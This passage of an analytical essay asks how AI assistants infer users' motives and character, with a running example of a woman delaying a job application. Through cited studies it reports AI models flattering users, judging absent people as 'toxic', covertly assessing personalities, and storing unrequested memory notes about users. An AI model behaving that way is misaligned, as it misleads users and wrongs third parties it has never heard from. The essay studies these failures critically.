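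The last column shows that the question was worth asking, because the assistant would have learned something from either answer. If Ruth had not been relieved, the probability of fear would have risen to 60%. Without asking, the assistant's best guess is fear, which has a 42% chance of being right. If it asks and then picks the most likely explanation, it will be right about 55% of the time. Confidently telling Ruth "you're afraid of failing" leaves the chance at 42%, and if she tends to agree with what she is told, her "yes" would barely change it.

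A question is of little use unless the answer would differ depending on which explanation is true. Nearly everyone who writes such a message would probably say "yes" to "Do you feel bad about putting it off?" It also helps to ask about something Ruth is in a position to know, such as how she felt when the deadline passed. The assistant should ask "how did you feel?" rather than "were you relieved?", which suggests the answer.

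The result depends heavily on one of the invented numbers. People who are afraid of something are often relieved when the threat goes away, so perhaps 0.3 is too low for fear. If it were 0.6, fear and not wanting the job would tie at about 40% each, and her relief would not help distinguish them. An assistant has no table of such probabilities, so it would have to ask something further, such as whether she would take the job if someone offered it tomorrow without an interview.

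The calculation also cannot reveal an explanation that the assistant left out. Ruth may have kept stopping because the form asks for the date she left university, and she never finished the degree she has claimed on her CV. Calculating the probabilities of the other three explanations would not reveal this, but an open question might. Even if the list is complete, the leading explanation, at 49%, is about as likely to be wrong as right. The assistant could tell Ruth that her relief makes it wonder whether she wants the job, but it would not be justified in telling her that she doesn't.

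### What models can infer about character

We have no verified answers about Ruth's motives, so nobody can count how often a model gets such questions right. But researchers have tested a related ability, estimating a person's character traits from what they say or write. Most of these studies use the *Big Five* (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and compare the model's estimates with the person's answers to a questionnaire. This is only a partial check, because the questionnaire can be wrong too.

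In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had 566 people each send 15 messages to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One had instructions to draw out information about the Big Five personality traits, another to get to know the user, and the third only to be a helpful assistant. GPT-4 then estimated each person's traits from the transcript.

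In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026), 108 people recorded themselves for about a minute a day, usually for two weeks, describing the day's most significant event. Six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the transcripts for five kinds of psychological difficulty, such as negative emotion and detachment from others. The researchers averaged the models' scores and compared them with the participants' own daily ratings.

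A correlation $r$ is hard to picture, but if scores follow a bell curve, it can be turned into a more familiar number. Take two people at random. The chance that the model puts them in the same order as their own answers do is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi} ,$$

which is 50% when $r = 0$, the same as tossing a coin. The last column of the table applies this formula to the average correlations in the two studies.

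| Study | What the model worked from | Average correlation with self-reports | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | A chat in which it asked about personality | 0.44 | 65% |
| Peters and colleagues | A chat in which it got to know the user | 0.22 | 57% |
| Peters and colleagues | A chat as a helpful assistant | 0.12 | 54% |
| Ringwald and colleagues | A person's diaries, taken together | 0.42 | 64% |
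| Ringwald and colleagues | One day's diary, against that person's usual level | 0.28 | 59% |

The first three rows are the most useful for Ruth's case. The same model did much better when it asked relevant questions, and was barely better than chance as an ordinary assistant. Participants found the chats with questions about personality as natural and pleasant as those in which the chatbot just got to know them. However, the chatbot had instructions not to reveal that it was evaluating them. An assistant should tell people what it is doing, and they might then answer differently.

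Ringwald and colleagues also found that people's own ratings of their antagonism (hostile or exploitative behaviour) included more impulsive and immoral conduct than the models' ratings did. The researchers suggest that people do not mention such conduct when they talk about their day but will admit to it on a questionnaire. The last row of the table, where the models were less accurate, is closer to Ruth's question than the row above it, since she wants to know about particular evenings and not her general level of worry.

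More text does not always make a model's personality estimates more accurate, though training on the task does help. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro read two years of people's Facebook posts. The best correlations with self-reports, corrected for measurement error in the questionnaire, ranged from only 0.18 for neuroticism to 0.31 for openness. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with 518 people, averaging nearly 3,000 words each. GPT-5 mini, with instructions but no special training, gave weak and inconsistent estimates. A version of GPT-4.1 mini trained on other participants' interviews and scores reached 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness in its better run.

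That is a high correlation, but the participants came from five earlier studies of groups such as firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis. If the groups' average scores differed, the model may partly have learned to recognise a speaker's group. *Language-Based AI Modeling of Personality Traits and Pathology from Life Narrative Interviews*, which used a single community sample of 1,409 older adults, reports correlations above 0.40 for a similarly trained model. Other people's descriptions of the participants also supported that model's scores.

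### Whether a model knows a person as well as friends do

A correlation of about 0.4 is close to how well friends and relatives agree with a person's self-ratings. Ringwald and colleagues compare their 0.42 with earlier estimates of 0.43 to 0.45 for people who know the person well. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for the Big Five and finds that models match or exceed the benchmark. The University of Michigan's news release about that study, *Say what’s on your mind*, opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. The release states later that the researchers did not test models against friends or family. They compared their results with figures from studies of other people.

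A model can also agree with a person's self-reports as much as a friend does without having as much information about the person. A friend might disagree with Ruth's self-rating because they have noticed something she hasn't. A model that works only from her own account may agree with her because it repeats her view of herself. If she calls herself a quitter in both her diary and the questionnaire, the model can match the questionnaire whether or not she actually quits things.

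Clinical interviews give a less circular check on the models' scores. Ringwald and colleagues had trainee psychologists interview the participants, and the models' scores correlated with the interviewers' ratings at 0.54 for negative emotion and 0.28 for detachment. The models' scores for antagonism and excessive rigidity did not reliably match the interviewers' ratings, although the participants' own daily ratings did no better.

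*Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5's personality ratings of 155 Czech participants with ratings by someone close to each participant and by two trained strangers. GPT-3.5 and the strangers based their ratings on four short letters written by each participant. Overall, the ratings by the person close to the participant came nearest to the participants' self-ratings. GPT-3.5 came second, ahead of the strangers, though its correlations with the self-ratings were low.

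GPT-3.5 seemed to judge agreeableness better than the people who knew the participants, but it did so by rating almost everyone as agreeable. Depending on how the request was worded, it gave high ratings to 84% to 91% of the letters by people who rated themselves as agreeable, but low ratings to only 5% to 15% of the letters by people who rated themselves as disagreeable. Most people call themselves agreeable, so a model can look accurate on average while missing nearly everyone who is different. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and newer models may not share this bias. It is still worth checking for this kind of error, because an assistant that guesses "fear of failure" for everyone who postpones something could make the same mistake and still be right fairly often.

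A humble assistant would notice when it has too little evidence to judge someone. In *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, Piastra and Catellani (2025) asked ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits from text and give a confidence score with each estimate. The estimates were moderately accurate, but ChatGPT 4 was poor at recognising when a text was unsuitable or too unrepresentative to judge someone from.

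Even an accurate estimate of Ruth's anxiety would not establish why she closed the form, since anxious people also decline jobs because they don't want them. Suppose a model correctly ranks her as more anxious than most people, and the assistant therefore starts with a 50% probability for fear of failure and 25% for each of the other explanations. After three postponements and her relief at the deadline, not wanting the job still leads, by 44% to 33%.

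### What a model assumes the user wants

Ruth also had a reason for writing to the assistant. She may want an honest assessment, or comfort after a bad week. The reply will suit one better than the other, so it depends on an inference about her motives even if it never mentions them.

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, tried to make such inferences explicit. They instructed models to describe the three most likely accounts of the user behind a message and to give each a probability. They call the results *Verbalized Assumptions*, using "assumption" as shorthand without claiming that models have beliefs. For messages about personal dilemmas, the most common two-word phrase in these descriptions was "seeking validation". One set of these messages came from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly,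 and the researchers chose posts whose writers were in the wrong. The phrase appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's outputs for these posts and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For a sample of more general requests, the most common phrases were about creative writing.

A model might produce such a description without its having any influence on the reply. To test this, the researchers also had models score each message from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, such as that the user wants emotional support or that the user is right. They then trained *linear probes*, simple statistical tools that look for a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a score. If $h$ is the model's internal activity as it writes and $v$ is the direction for one assumption, they could strengthen or weaken the assumption by replacing $h$ with

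$$h + \alpha v ,$$

where a positive $\alpha$ strengthens it and a negative $\alpha$ weakens it. When they strengthened the assumption that the user wanted emotional support, Llama models gave more emotional validation, and when they weakened it, the models gave less. That is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation between descriptions and replies would be.

The link explains only part of sycophancy. There was a small effect on whether models accepted a user's doubtful premises and little effect on factual errors. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the replies more evasive, perhaps because the models treated objectivity as a reason to avoid taking a view.

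The assumptions were often reasonable readings of the messages. When people rated the accuracy of the description they thought best, GPT-4o's averaged 4.3 out of 5. Cheng and colleagues think models may be applying the norms of conversation between people to conversations with an AI. The researchers wrote messages that hinted at a wish for reassurance and asked people what kind of support each called for. Reassurance or comfort made up 94% of the answers when the message was addressed to another person, but 58% when people imagined sending it to an AI. The rest of those imagining an AI expected information or advice.

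Two things weaken this comparison. The first group judged what the writer was seeking, while the second said what they would expect from an AI, and people may want more comfort from an AI than they expect to get. Also, 58% is still a majority, so an assistant that assumed everyone who wrote such a message wanted information would be wrong more often than one that assumed everyone wanted reassurance.

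It therefore makes sense for the assistant to ask Ruth whether she wants a frank opinion or would rather talk about her week, since she can easily answer. Having the model write down its assumptions before replying is not a substitute, because Cheng and colleagues found that this could make the reply more sycophantic.

### People who are not in the conversation

Suppose Ruth adds that she asked her old manager for a reference two weeks ago and has heard nothing, then asks, "Is she punishing me for leaving?" Everything the assistant knows about the manager comes from Ruth. It cannot ask the manager how she feels, and the manager cannot object to what it tells Ruth. Ruth's first-person authority does not help either, because it covers only her own feelings.

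Ruth can mislead the assistant without saying anything false. Suppose her manager made ten remarks to her in her last month, seven friendly and three curt. Now that Ruth suspects a grudge, she remembers and reports the curt ones. She reports each accurately, but together they make the manager seem hostile. Another employee without that suspicion might have reported the other seven. So before the assistant treats the three remarks as evidence, it has to consider why Ruth chose them, and it could ask whether the manager had ever been kind to her.

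Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found that Claude sometimes judged absent people in a user's life, calling them "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive", and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what mattered to the user. They used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025 for *disempowerment potential*, the potential for a conversation to lead users to false beliefs, to value judgments that are not really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values.

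Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Distorted value judgments include both verdicts on character and judgments about the user's own worth or direction in life, so there is no separate rate for verdicts on character. Mild cases of each kind occurred in about one conversation in 50 to 70. The overall rate was under 1% in conversations about science and technology and about 9.5% in those about relationships and lifestyle, which would include most questions like Ruth's.

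These are rates of potential harm, because the researchers usually could not see what a user went on to believe or do. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and the researchers checked its classifications against human labels. Some conversations did show signs of actual harm. Users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, often at their own request, and then wrote that they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Anthropic stresses that these users were seldom passive, and that they sought verdicts and scripts and mostly accepted them without argument.

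Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that a user had acted on a distorted value judgment or a script. But it stayed high when users had apparently come to believe something false and acted on it, presumably because they still believed it. People choose which conversations to rate, so these figures may not hold for all users, but they are a reason to distrust approval as a measure of whether an interpretation was good.

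Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. The models may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal matters or to rate such conversations.

### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic's April 2026 study of personal guidance measured sycophancy, a more common failing. An automated grader judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people sought guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. These figures are not comparable with the rates of severe disempowerment, because they include much milder behaviour and cover only people who had asked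 what to do.

In relationship conversations, Claude often agreed that the absent person was in the wrong, although it had heard only one side. It also helped some users interpret ordinary friendliness as romantic interest, because they asked it to. Users pushed back in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% for other subjects. Across the study, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% where they did not. If Ruth answered a cautious reply with "you don't know her, she's always been like this", the assistant would be more likely to agree with her about the manager, although she had given it nothing it could check.

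Anthropic used these patterns to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The company wrote artificial conversations in which users criticised Claude's first assessment or gave a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two replies to each, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's guidelines. To test the new models, the company had them continue the opening parts of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as the new model's own. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and both new models also improved on other subjects.

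The test was deliberately hard, so the result does not mean that the 25% rate in ordinary relationship conversations fell by half. Many other things changed between the models, and Anthropic does not claim that the new training data caused the improvement. Claude models also did the grading and could share blind spots with the models they graded.

A test for sycophancy can also misjudge an assistant's readings of people. If Ruth says her manager bears a grudge and the assistant replies, "your manager is obviously just busy," it would probably pass because it disagreed with her frankly, but it knows no more about the manager than if it had agreed. Sometimes an assistant is also wrong to hold its position when challenged. If it says Ruth is afraid of failing and she answers that she was only relieved, it should change its mind, because her answer is evidence about her own feelings. A grader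 that rewards firmness has to distinguish such evidence from mere pressure.

The assistant could say that the manager's two weeks of silence could mean a grudge, a holiday or a lost email, and that it can't tell which from Ruth's message. It can still help, because Ruth needs a reference whatever the manager feels. A short, friendly reminder would suit all three cases, and the manager's reply would probably be better evidence than the silence.

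## Life stories, and readings that change what they describe

Whether Ruth's manager bears a grudge does not depend on what the assistant says about it, but whether Ruth gives up might.

### How people turn their lives into stories

Psychologists call a person's self-narrative their *narrative identity*. *Narrative Identity* (McAdams and McLean, 2013) describes it as an evolving story that gives a life some unity and purpose. Researchers ask people to describe scenes from their lives, then code the answers for patterns. One pattern is the *redemption* sequence, in which something bad leads to something good, as when a woman says her father's death brought her closer to the rest of her family. Another is the *contamination* sequence, in which something good turns bad. One narrator was excited about a promotion until learning that a friend had lost his job because of it.

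People who tell redemptive stories, or who present themselves as able to influence what happens to them, tend to have better mental health, but it is harder to tell which causes which. In one study, psychotherapy patients wrote a short account of their treatment before each of at least 12 sessions, and their accounts began to stress their own control over their lives before their symptoms eased. That order fits the idea that a better story helps people recover, but the patients may also have noticed early signs of recovery that the symptom scores did not capture. There are also exceptions, such as boys in early adolescence, among whom those who drew more conclusions about themselves from their experiences tended to have lower well-being. An assistant therefore has little basis for giving Ruth's story a hopeful ending on the grounds that hopeful endings are healthy.

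Listeners affect these stories. McAdams and McLean cite experiments in which people told fuller stories about themselves to attentive listeners than to distracted ones. In another study, when romantic partners agreed more about what a shared memory meant, the person who told it was more likely to keep that meaning over time. Nobody in these studies talked to an AI, but an assistant never looks distracted and often agrees. If it agrees that Ruth always gives up, the idea may last longer, even though the agreement adds no evidence for it.

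Dan McAdams, who developed the theory, has changed his mind about how complete these stories are. In *Narrative Identity and the Redemptive Self*, McAdams (2022) recalls first thinking of identity as something like a Victorian novel in the mind. He now compares it to an anthology of loosely related short stories that people tell in different situations and that may conflict. "I always give up" could be the story Ruth tells on bad evenings, while her sister usually hears a different one.

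McAdams also came to see how much people borrow from their culture when they tell their life stories. When he presented his findings on redemptive life stories at a conference in the Netherlands, a woman in the audience remarked that they sounded very American, and he later decided she was probably right. He warns that a culture's most popular story can crowd out others that would suit some people better. A language model trained on a great deal of American writing might default to the redemptive plot, though McAdams does not discuss this.

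### Whether people need a story to be who they are

The philosopher Marya Schechtman makes the stronger claim that a self-narrative is part of what makes someone who they are. Metapsychology's review of her 1996 book, *The Constitution of Selves*, explains that she separates two questions about identity. The *reidentification question* is what makes someone the same person as at an earlier time. The *characterisation question* is which traits, actions and experiences are truly a person's own, and she answers this one with self-narrative. Ruth is plainly the same human being who dropped a pottery class years ago, but Schechtman's question is whether giving up is part of who she is.

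In an interview, *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, Schechtman says people need a self-narrative only to be what she calls *moral selves*, who can take responsibility for what they did and plan for what they will do. A baby or someone with advanced dementia is still a person in a more basic sense. The narrative also stays mostly in the background. Schechtman does not recite her life story when she answers the interviewer, but she writes as a philosopher at a certain stage of her career, and that affects what she says.

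Schechtman holds that a self-narrative has to fit the basic facts of a life, though people may disagree about what those facts mean. Nor can other people make a story about someone true by telling it. So even a theory that gives self-narratives this much importance does not imply that Ruth is a quitter just because she believes she is, or because an assistant agrees.

Galen Strawson thinks this approach wrongly generalizes from one kind of person to everyone. *Against Narrativity* (2004) rejects both the psychological claim that people normally experience their lives as stories and the ethical claim that they should. Strawson distinguishes *Diachronic* people, who feel that the self they are now was there in the distant past and will be there in the future, from *Episodic* people, who have little or no such feeling. He considers himself Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat, with the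 water rushing up toward him, but does not feel that it happened to the self he is now.

Strawson thinks Episodic people can still learn from their past, just as musicians improve through practice without recalling each session. They can also be loyal. Montaigne, whom he counts as Episodic, complained of a terrible memory but was famous for his friendship with Étienne de La Boétie.

Strawson relies largely on his own experience and his reading of other writers, so he cannot establish how common Episodic people are. But a few exceptions are enough to disprove a claim about everyone, and McAdams now accepts at least one. He argues, largely from published accounts, that Donald Trump has almost no narrative identity, and suggests that the case may be unique. Strawson would expect many people to lack a narrative identity and would see nothing wrong with that.

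Strawson also argues that storytelling leads people away from the truth about themselves. He says that retelling smooths and improves a story, and he cites research suggesting that each conscious recall alters the memory. This doesn't fully support his conclusion, because an altered memory is not always less accurate, and Ruth could check hers against her diary. Strawson accepts that people can tell stories without falsifying anything, as a good journalist does, and he says he is guessing that self-narration usually does more harm than good.

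Other objections to the theories draw on the experience of mental illness. Mackenzie (2010) discusses the autobiography of Elyn Saks, who has schizophrenia, and argues that it casts doubt on Strawson's idea of an Episodic self and supports the claim that people need narrative to live well. The autobiography may support that claim for Saks but not for everyone. Plantikow (2020), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, criticises Schechtman for treating reality as self-evident, when deciding what makes sense takes interpretation. According to Plantikow, this view excludes many people with psychiatric disabilities from full personhood. An assistant faces a similar problem when it has to decide which parts of a user's story to treat as plain fact.

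An assistant cannot know in advance whether Ruth thinks of her life as a story. Asking "What chapter of your life is this?" might help one user and mean nothing to another. The assistant can still help an Episodic user find causes. Strawson points out that people can learn in therapy how a childhood event affected them without turning it into a story, just as they can learn that a scar came from falling out of a pram.

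### What can be false in "I always give up"

A life story can satisfy the person who tells it and still be wrong. The psychoanalyst Donald Spence made this distinction in *Narrative Truth and Historical Truth* (1982), which includes the chapter *Narrative Fit and Becoming True*. An account has *historical truth* if it matches what happened, and *narrative truth* if it connects the pieces of a life into a coherent whole that the person finds convincing. Spence thought that analysts often give patients accounts with narrative truth without being able to establish their historical truth, and that such accounts can still help them.

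The term "narrative truth" is risky because it can make a satisfying account sound accurate. An interpretation that gives someone a coherent childhood may also give them false memories of it, as the experiment with dream interpretations suggested. An account can also be only partly accurate. Strawson mentions John Dean, who testified at the Watergate hearings about his conversations with President Nixon. The missing tapes, when they turned up, showed that Dean had been right about people's basic positions but wrong about their exact words in particular conversations.

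"I always give up" also mixes claims that need different treatment. Suppose Ruth started ten projects in the past five years, finished six, including a degree, and dropped four.

| What "I always give up" implies | What could settle it | What the assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth never finishes anything | Her record, which includes six finished projects | Correct it |
| Dropping the other four was giving up | Why she stopped, and what she means by "giving up" | Ask about them, since she may have left a class because it moved to another town |
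| The four matter more than the six | Nothing in the record alone | Leave the emphasis to her |
| She will give up this time too | What she does next | Tell her that the record does not settle it |

The assistant might reply, "You've told me about six things you finished and four you dropped, so 'always' isn't right. Which of them are on your mind when you think about this job?" This corrects the false part and leaves the rest to Ruth. "You're actually someone who perseveres" would go too far, because the record fits either description about equally well and the assistant would be replacing her choice of emphasis with its own. The assistant also has to mention the four projects she dropped, since listing only her successes would steer her towards a different story without stating anything false.

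Ruth may answer that the four were the only ones she cared about. The assistant has no fact that refutes her answer, and the count of six to four is irrelevant to it. The assistant can still ask about her answer, because she may have forgotten how much the degree meant to her at the time. It can also tell her that another person with the same record might stress the degree, as long as it does not present that emphasis as the correct one.

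This division fits both theories. Schechtman allows people to choose what to emphasize, but not to deny provable facts. McAdams writes that life stories rest on autobiographical facts but go well beyond them, because people select from their experience and imagine both past and future.

### Descriptions that change people

The fourth row of the table is unusual because Ruth's belief about what she will do can affect what she does. The philosopher Ian Hacking called a general form of this the *looping effect*. People may learn how others classify them and behave differently as a result, whereas a quark does not change when physicists classify it. The classification may then no longer fit, so experts revise it, and the revised version affects people in turn.

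One of Hacking's examples is multiple personality. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in patients who seemed to have two or three personalities. By his account, more and more unhappy people then showed the expected symptoms, the average number of personalities rose to 17 within a decade, and psychiatrists came to expect this. It is hard to tell from such a history how much the patients changed and how much their doctors looked harder. Hacking was also writing about categories that clinics and the media spread through a whole society. An assistant's remark reaches one person, but an assistant that calls thousands of users "avoidant" also helps to spread a category.

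An experiment can separate the effect of a description from its accuracy. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, recruited 566 people online to play the borrower in a game with real money. An investor starts with 10 units and can either keep them or hand them all over, in which case the borrower receives 30 units and can return any amount, including nothing. Before the game, the borrowers answered questions about themselves. An algorithm used 12 of each borrower's answers to predict whether that person would return more than 10 units, which would leave the investor better off.

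A baseline group heard nothing about predictions and returned 12.15 units on average. The other borrowers learned who had made the prediction, an algorithm or human experts, and whether the investor had seen it. Each of them decided what to return under both possible predictions before learning which one they had received, so the researchers could see how the same person responded to each.

| Source of the prediction | Had the investor seen it? | Returned if the prediction was "more than 10" | Returned if it was "10 or less" |
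|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Yes | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Algorithm | No | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Human experts | Yes | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Human experts | No | 13.58 | 10.74 |

In every row, the borrowers returned more than the baseline group after the generous prediction and less after the selfish one. The drop was largest when the investor had seen an algorithm's selfish prediction and invested anyway. Bauer and Gill suggest that these borrowers decided the investor did not expect much back, which gave them an excuse to keep the money.

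The change came mainly from wrong predictions. Bauer and Gill used a separate survey question to classify borrowers as generous or selfish by inclination. When the investor had seen the algorithm's prediction, generous borrowers returned 9.49 units if the algorithm had labelled them selfish, compared with 13.73 in the baseline group. Selfish borrowers returned 12.46 units if labelled generous, compared with 9.41. Correct predictions had no significant effect. The survey question correctly sorted only 63.4% of the baseline group, so some of the "wrong" predictions may have been right.

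The same algorithm was also 19.4% more accurate among borrowers who learned that the investor had seen its prediction than in the baseline group. Judging an assistant by whether its forecasts come true can therefore mislead, because a forecast can change what people do. Suppose 100 people are hesitating over an application and 50 of them would send it. An assistant tells all 100 that they will probably put it off again, and ten of the 50 are discouraged and decide not to send it. The forecast is now right for 60 people instead of 50, although the assistant knows no more about them than before.

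### How far the experiment applies to conversation

The experiment is good evidence that a prediction can change the behaviour it is about, but weaker evidence that it changes how people see themselves. The borrowers made their decisions before they knew what the algorithm had predicted, so they were not reacting to the news that it had classed them as selfish. Their behaviour also closely followed what they thought the investor expected of them. When the researchers controlled for these beliefs, the effects of the predictions became negligible. The researchers also considered whether the predictions had changed how borrowers saw themselves, but borrowers' trust in the prediction made no significant difference, which counts against that explanation.

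No investor is involved when Ruth talks to an assistant, so the nearest comparison is with borrowers who learned of an algorithm's prediction that the investor had not seen. Across all these borrowers, the shifts fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, though they were significant where the prediction was wrong. The shifts were also larger among people with low self-esteem. Bauer and Gill's self-esteem comparison was exploratory and needs replicating, but it is a reason for care with someone who already calls herself a quitter.

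Other differences could make the effect of a conversation weaker or stronger. Ruth can argue with an assistant, which the borrowers could not do with a score, and she might send the application to prove the assistant wrong. But the borrowers played only once, for a few dollars, and the study did not test whether the effect lasted. An assistant can repeat a reading for months and support it with details from her life.

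When the investor had not seen the prediction, borrowers responded about equally to an algorithm and to human experts, which suggests that part of the effect has nothing to do with AI. A teacher who tells a pupil "you never finish anything" takes a similar risk.

If the assistant has to say something about the future, it can describe what the outcome depends on. "You've put this off three times, each time late in the evening, so a morning might go better" gives Ruth something to try. "You'll probably put it off again" may be just as well supported, but it only gives her an expectation that she may then fulfill.

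### What ChatGPT remembers about its users

An assistant can repeat a reading for months only if it keeps a record. ChatGPT's record, called *memory*, includes short notes about the user. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied these notes in data that 80 ChatGPT users had requested under European privacy law and donated. The data contained 2,050 notes from 65 of the users.

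ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without an explicit request. The researchers identified requests by searching for terms such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed some that users worded differently. About 52% of entries held psychological information, a broad category in which most entries recorded a desire, such as a preference or a goal. But one example, which ChatGPT could easily have written about Ruth, recorded that a user has a fear of failure, particularly about major career decisions.

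Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what users had said, but this figure measures shared words. On average, 84% of the words in an entry also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories, while the overlap with the message that triggered the entry was 47%. Shared words are a crude test of grounding, since "Ruth fears failure" and "Ruth does not fear failure" have most of their words in common.

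In a second test, which came closer to assessing meaning, GPT-4o judged how well each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were unwarranted, because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded. Others were justified, as when a user asked for "bands like Nirvana" and ChatGPT saved that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the entry does not record that it was a guess.

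The sample was small and mostly from Europe and the United States, and ChatGPT's memory may work differently now. Still, most entries seem to have accurately reflected the conversations they came from.

### Why a faithful memory can still mislead

Suppose Ruth types "I always give up" late on a bad evening, and the assistant saves "Ruth always gives up on things". The entry is faithful to what she wrote, but it is false, because she finished six out of ten projects. It also omits the date and her mood, and records her claim as a fact. If she has an anthology of stories about herself, as McAdams suggests, the assistant has saved only one and may treat it as the whole collection. "On 3 March, after a bad day, Ruth said that she always gives up" would be both faithful and true.

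People also write to assistants about things other than themselves. Ruth might ask for help with a letter from a character in her novel, or describe a friend's problem as her own. A note from such a conversation could match her words closely without describing her.

A stored reading can produce more evidence for itself. Suppose the assistant has saved the note "Ruth has a fear of failure". A month later, Ruth asks why she has not returned a call from a letting agent. The assistant reads the note along with her question and suggests that she fears being turned down for the flat. She agrees, and the assistant saves a second note that she avoided the agent out of fear. When she puts off a driving test in the summer, the assistant has two notes that point to the same explanation, and it may save a third.

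The three notes look like three observations, but the second and third depend on the first. Suppose the assistant starts with a 30% probability that fear of failure is a lasting trait of Ruth's, and that each independent observation is twice as likely if it is. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not, and after $n$ independent observations they are

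$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 2^n .$$

One observation raises the probability to about 46%, and three raise it to about 77%. If the last two notes only repeat the first, the probability should stay at about 46%. An assistant that counts all three as separate observations will be far too confident, even if each note accurately records what Ruth agreed to.

Dash and colleagues see a possible sign of such influence in their data. The overlap in wording rose from 70% to 84% when they added memories from past conversations to the comparison. This is weak evidence, because a longer text will usually match more of any entry and because people return to the same subjects. The researchers studied how ChatGPT's notes arose and did not test how the notes affected its later answers.

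The assistant can avoid some double counting if each note records whether Ruth said something herself, agreed to it or never mentioned it. It also helps if Ruth can see and correct the notes, but a correction may come too late to undo their effect. If she has heard for six months that she fears failure, she may have stopped applying for jobs, and a note that was wrong at first could have become true.

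## How much authority an assistant should claim

An assistant whose interpretations can change the person they describe needs a policy on how strongly to state them. Suppose Ruth has told the assistant that she felt relieved when the deadline passed, and she asks again why she keeps putting off the application. Using the invented numbers from earlier, the most likely explanation is that she did not want the job (49%), followed by overload (26%) and fear of failure (25%). The assistant could take one of four positions in its reply.

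| Position | Reply to Ruth |
|---|---|
| Ask questions and offer no readings | "What was going through your mind when you closed the form?" |
| Offer several readings and leave the verdict to her | "You might not want the job, you might be afraid of being turned down, or you might just have had too much on. Which sounds right?" |
| Give a best reading with reasons and invite correction | "My best guess is that you don't much want this job, because you were relieved when the deadline passed. I'd change my mind if you'd take it tomorrow without an interview. Would you?" |
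| Speak as an expert where the evidence is strong | "People mostly put off tasks they find unpleasant, and being an anxious person has less to do with it than you might think. I can't tell from that why you put this one off." |

### Asking questions and offering no readings

An assistant that only asks questions cannot openly talk Ruth into a false account of herself. Her answers also remain useful as evidence, because she hasn't heard a theory she might try to fit. In *The Client Is the Expert* (1992), the best-known defence of this approach, the family therapists Harlene Anderson and Harold Goolishian argued that therapists should adopt a *not-knowing* stance, asking questions to learn more about what the client has just said rather than to confirm a theory. A therapist who already believes that delay comes from fear is likely to interpret whatever Ruth says as a sign of fear.

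But questions can also contain interpretations. "What are you afraid will happen if you send it?" assumes that Ruth is afraid. Open questions avoid this, but Ruth asked for help with something she could not work out alone, and the assistant may have noticed something she missed. If it sees that her relief suggests she isn't afraid and doesn't tell her, it has decided for her that she is better off not knowing.

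Anderson and Goolishian thought therapists should bring their experience and opinions to the conversation without treating them as better founded than the client's. This is a good answer to the complaint about leading questions, but a weaker defence of withholding opinions, because a therapist who offers an opinion on equal terms is no longer only asking questions.

### Offering several readings

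A list of explanations is the accurate answer when the evidence does not favor one of them, as was the case before Ruth mentioned her relief. A list also suits her dream, which may have no single meaning. Her choice from a list is better evidence than a "yes" to a single suggestion.

Asking "Which sounds right?" is a problem when some of the readings are better than others. The assistant presents an explanation with a 49% chance of being right and one with a 25% chance as equals. It also asks Ruth to decide by feel what caused her behaviour, which people often get wrong. If she picks the most comfortable explanation, she may choose overload, which has a 26% chance of being right. The assistant would then have avoided responsibility and left her with a worse answer than it could have given.

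The assistant can avoid this by asking Ruth to choose first, then telling her which reading it finds likelier and why. Her choice stays informative and she is not left with a false impression, but the assistant still ends up giving her its best reading.

### Giving a best reading and inviting correction

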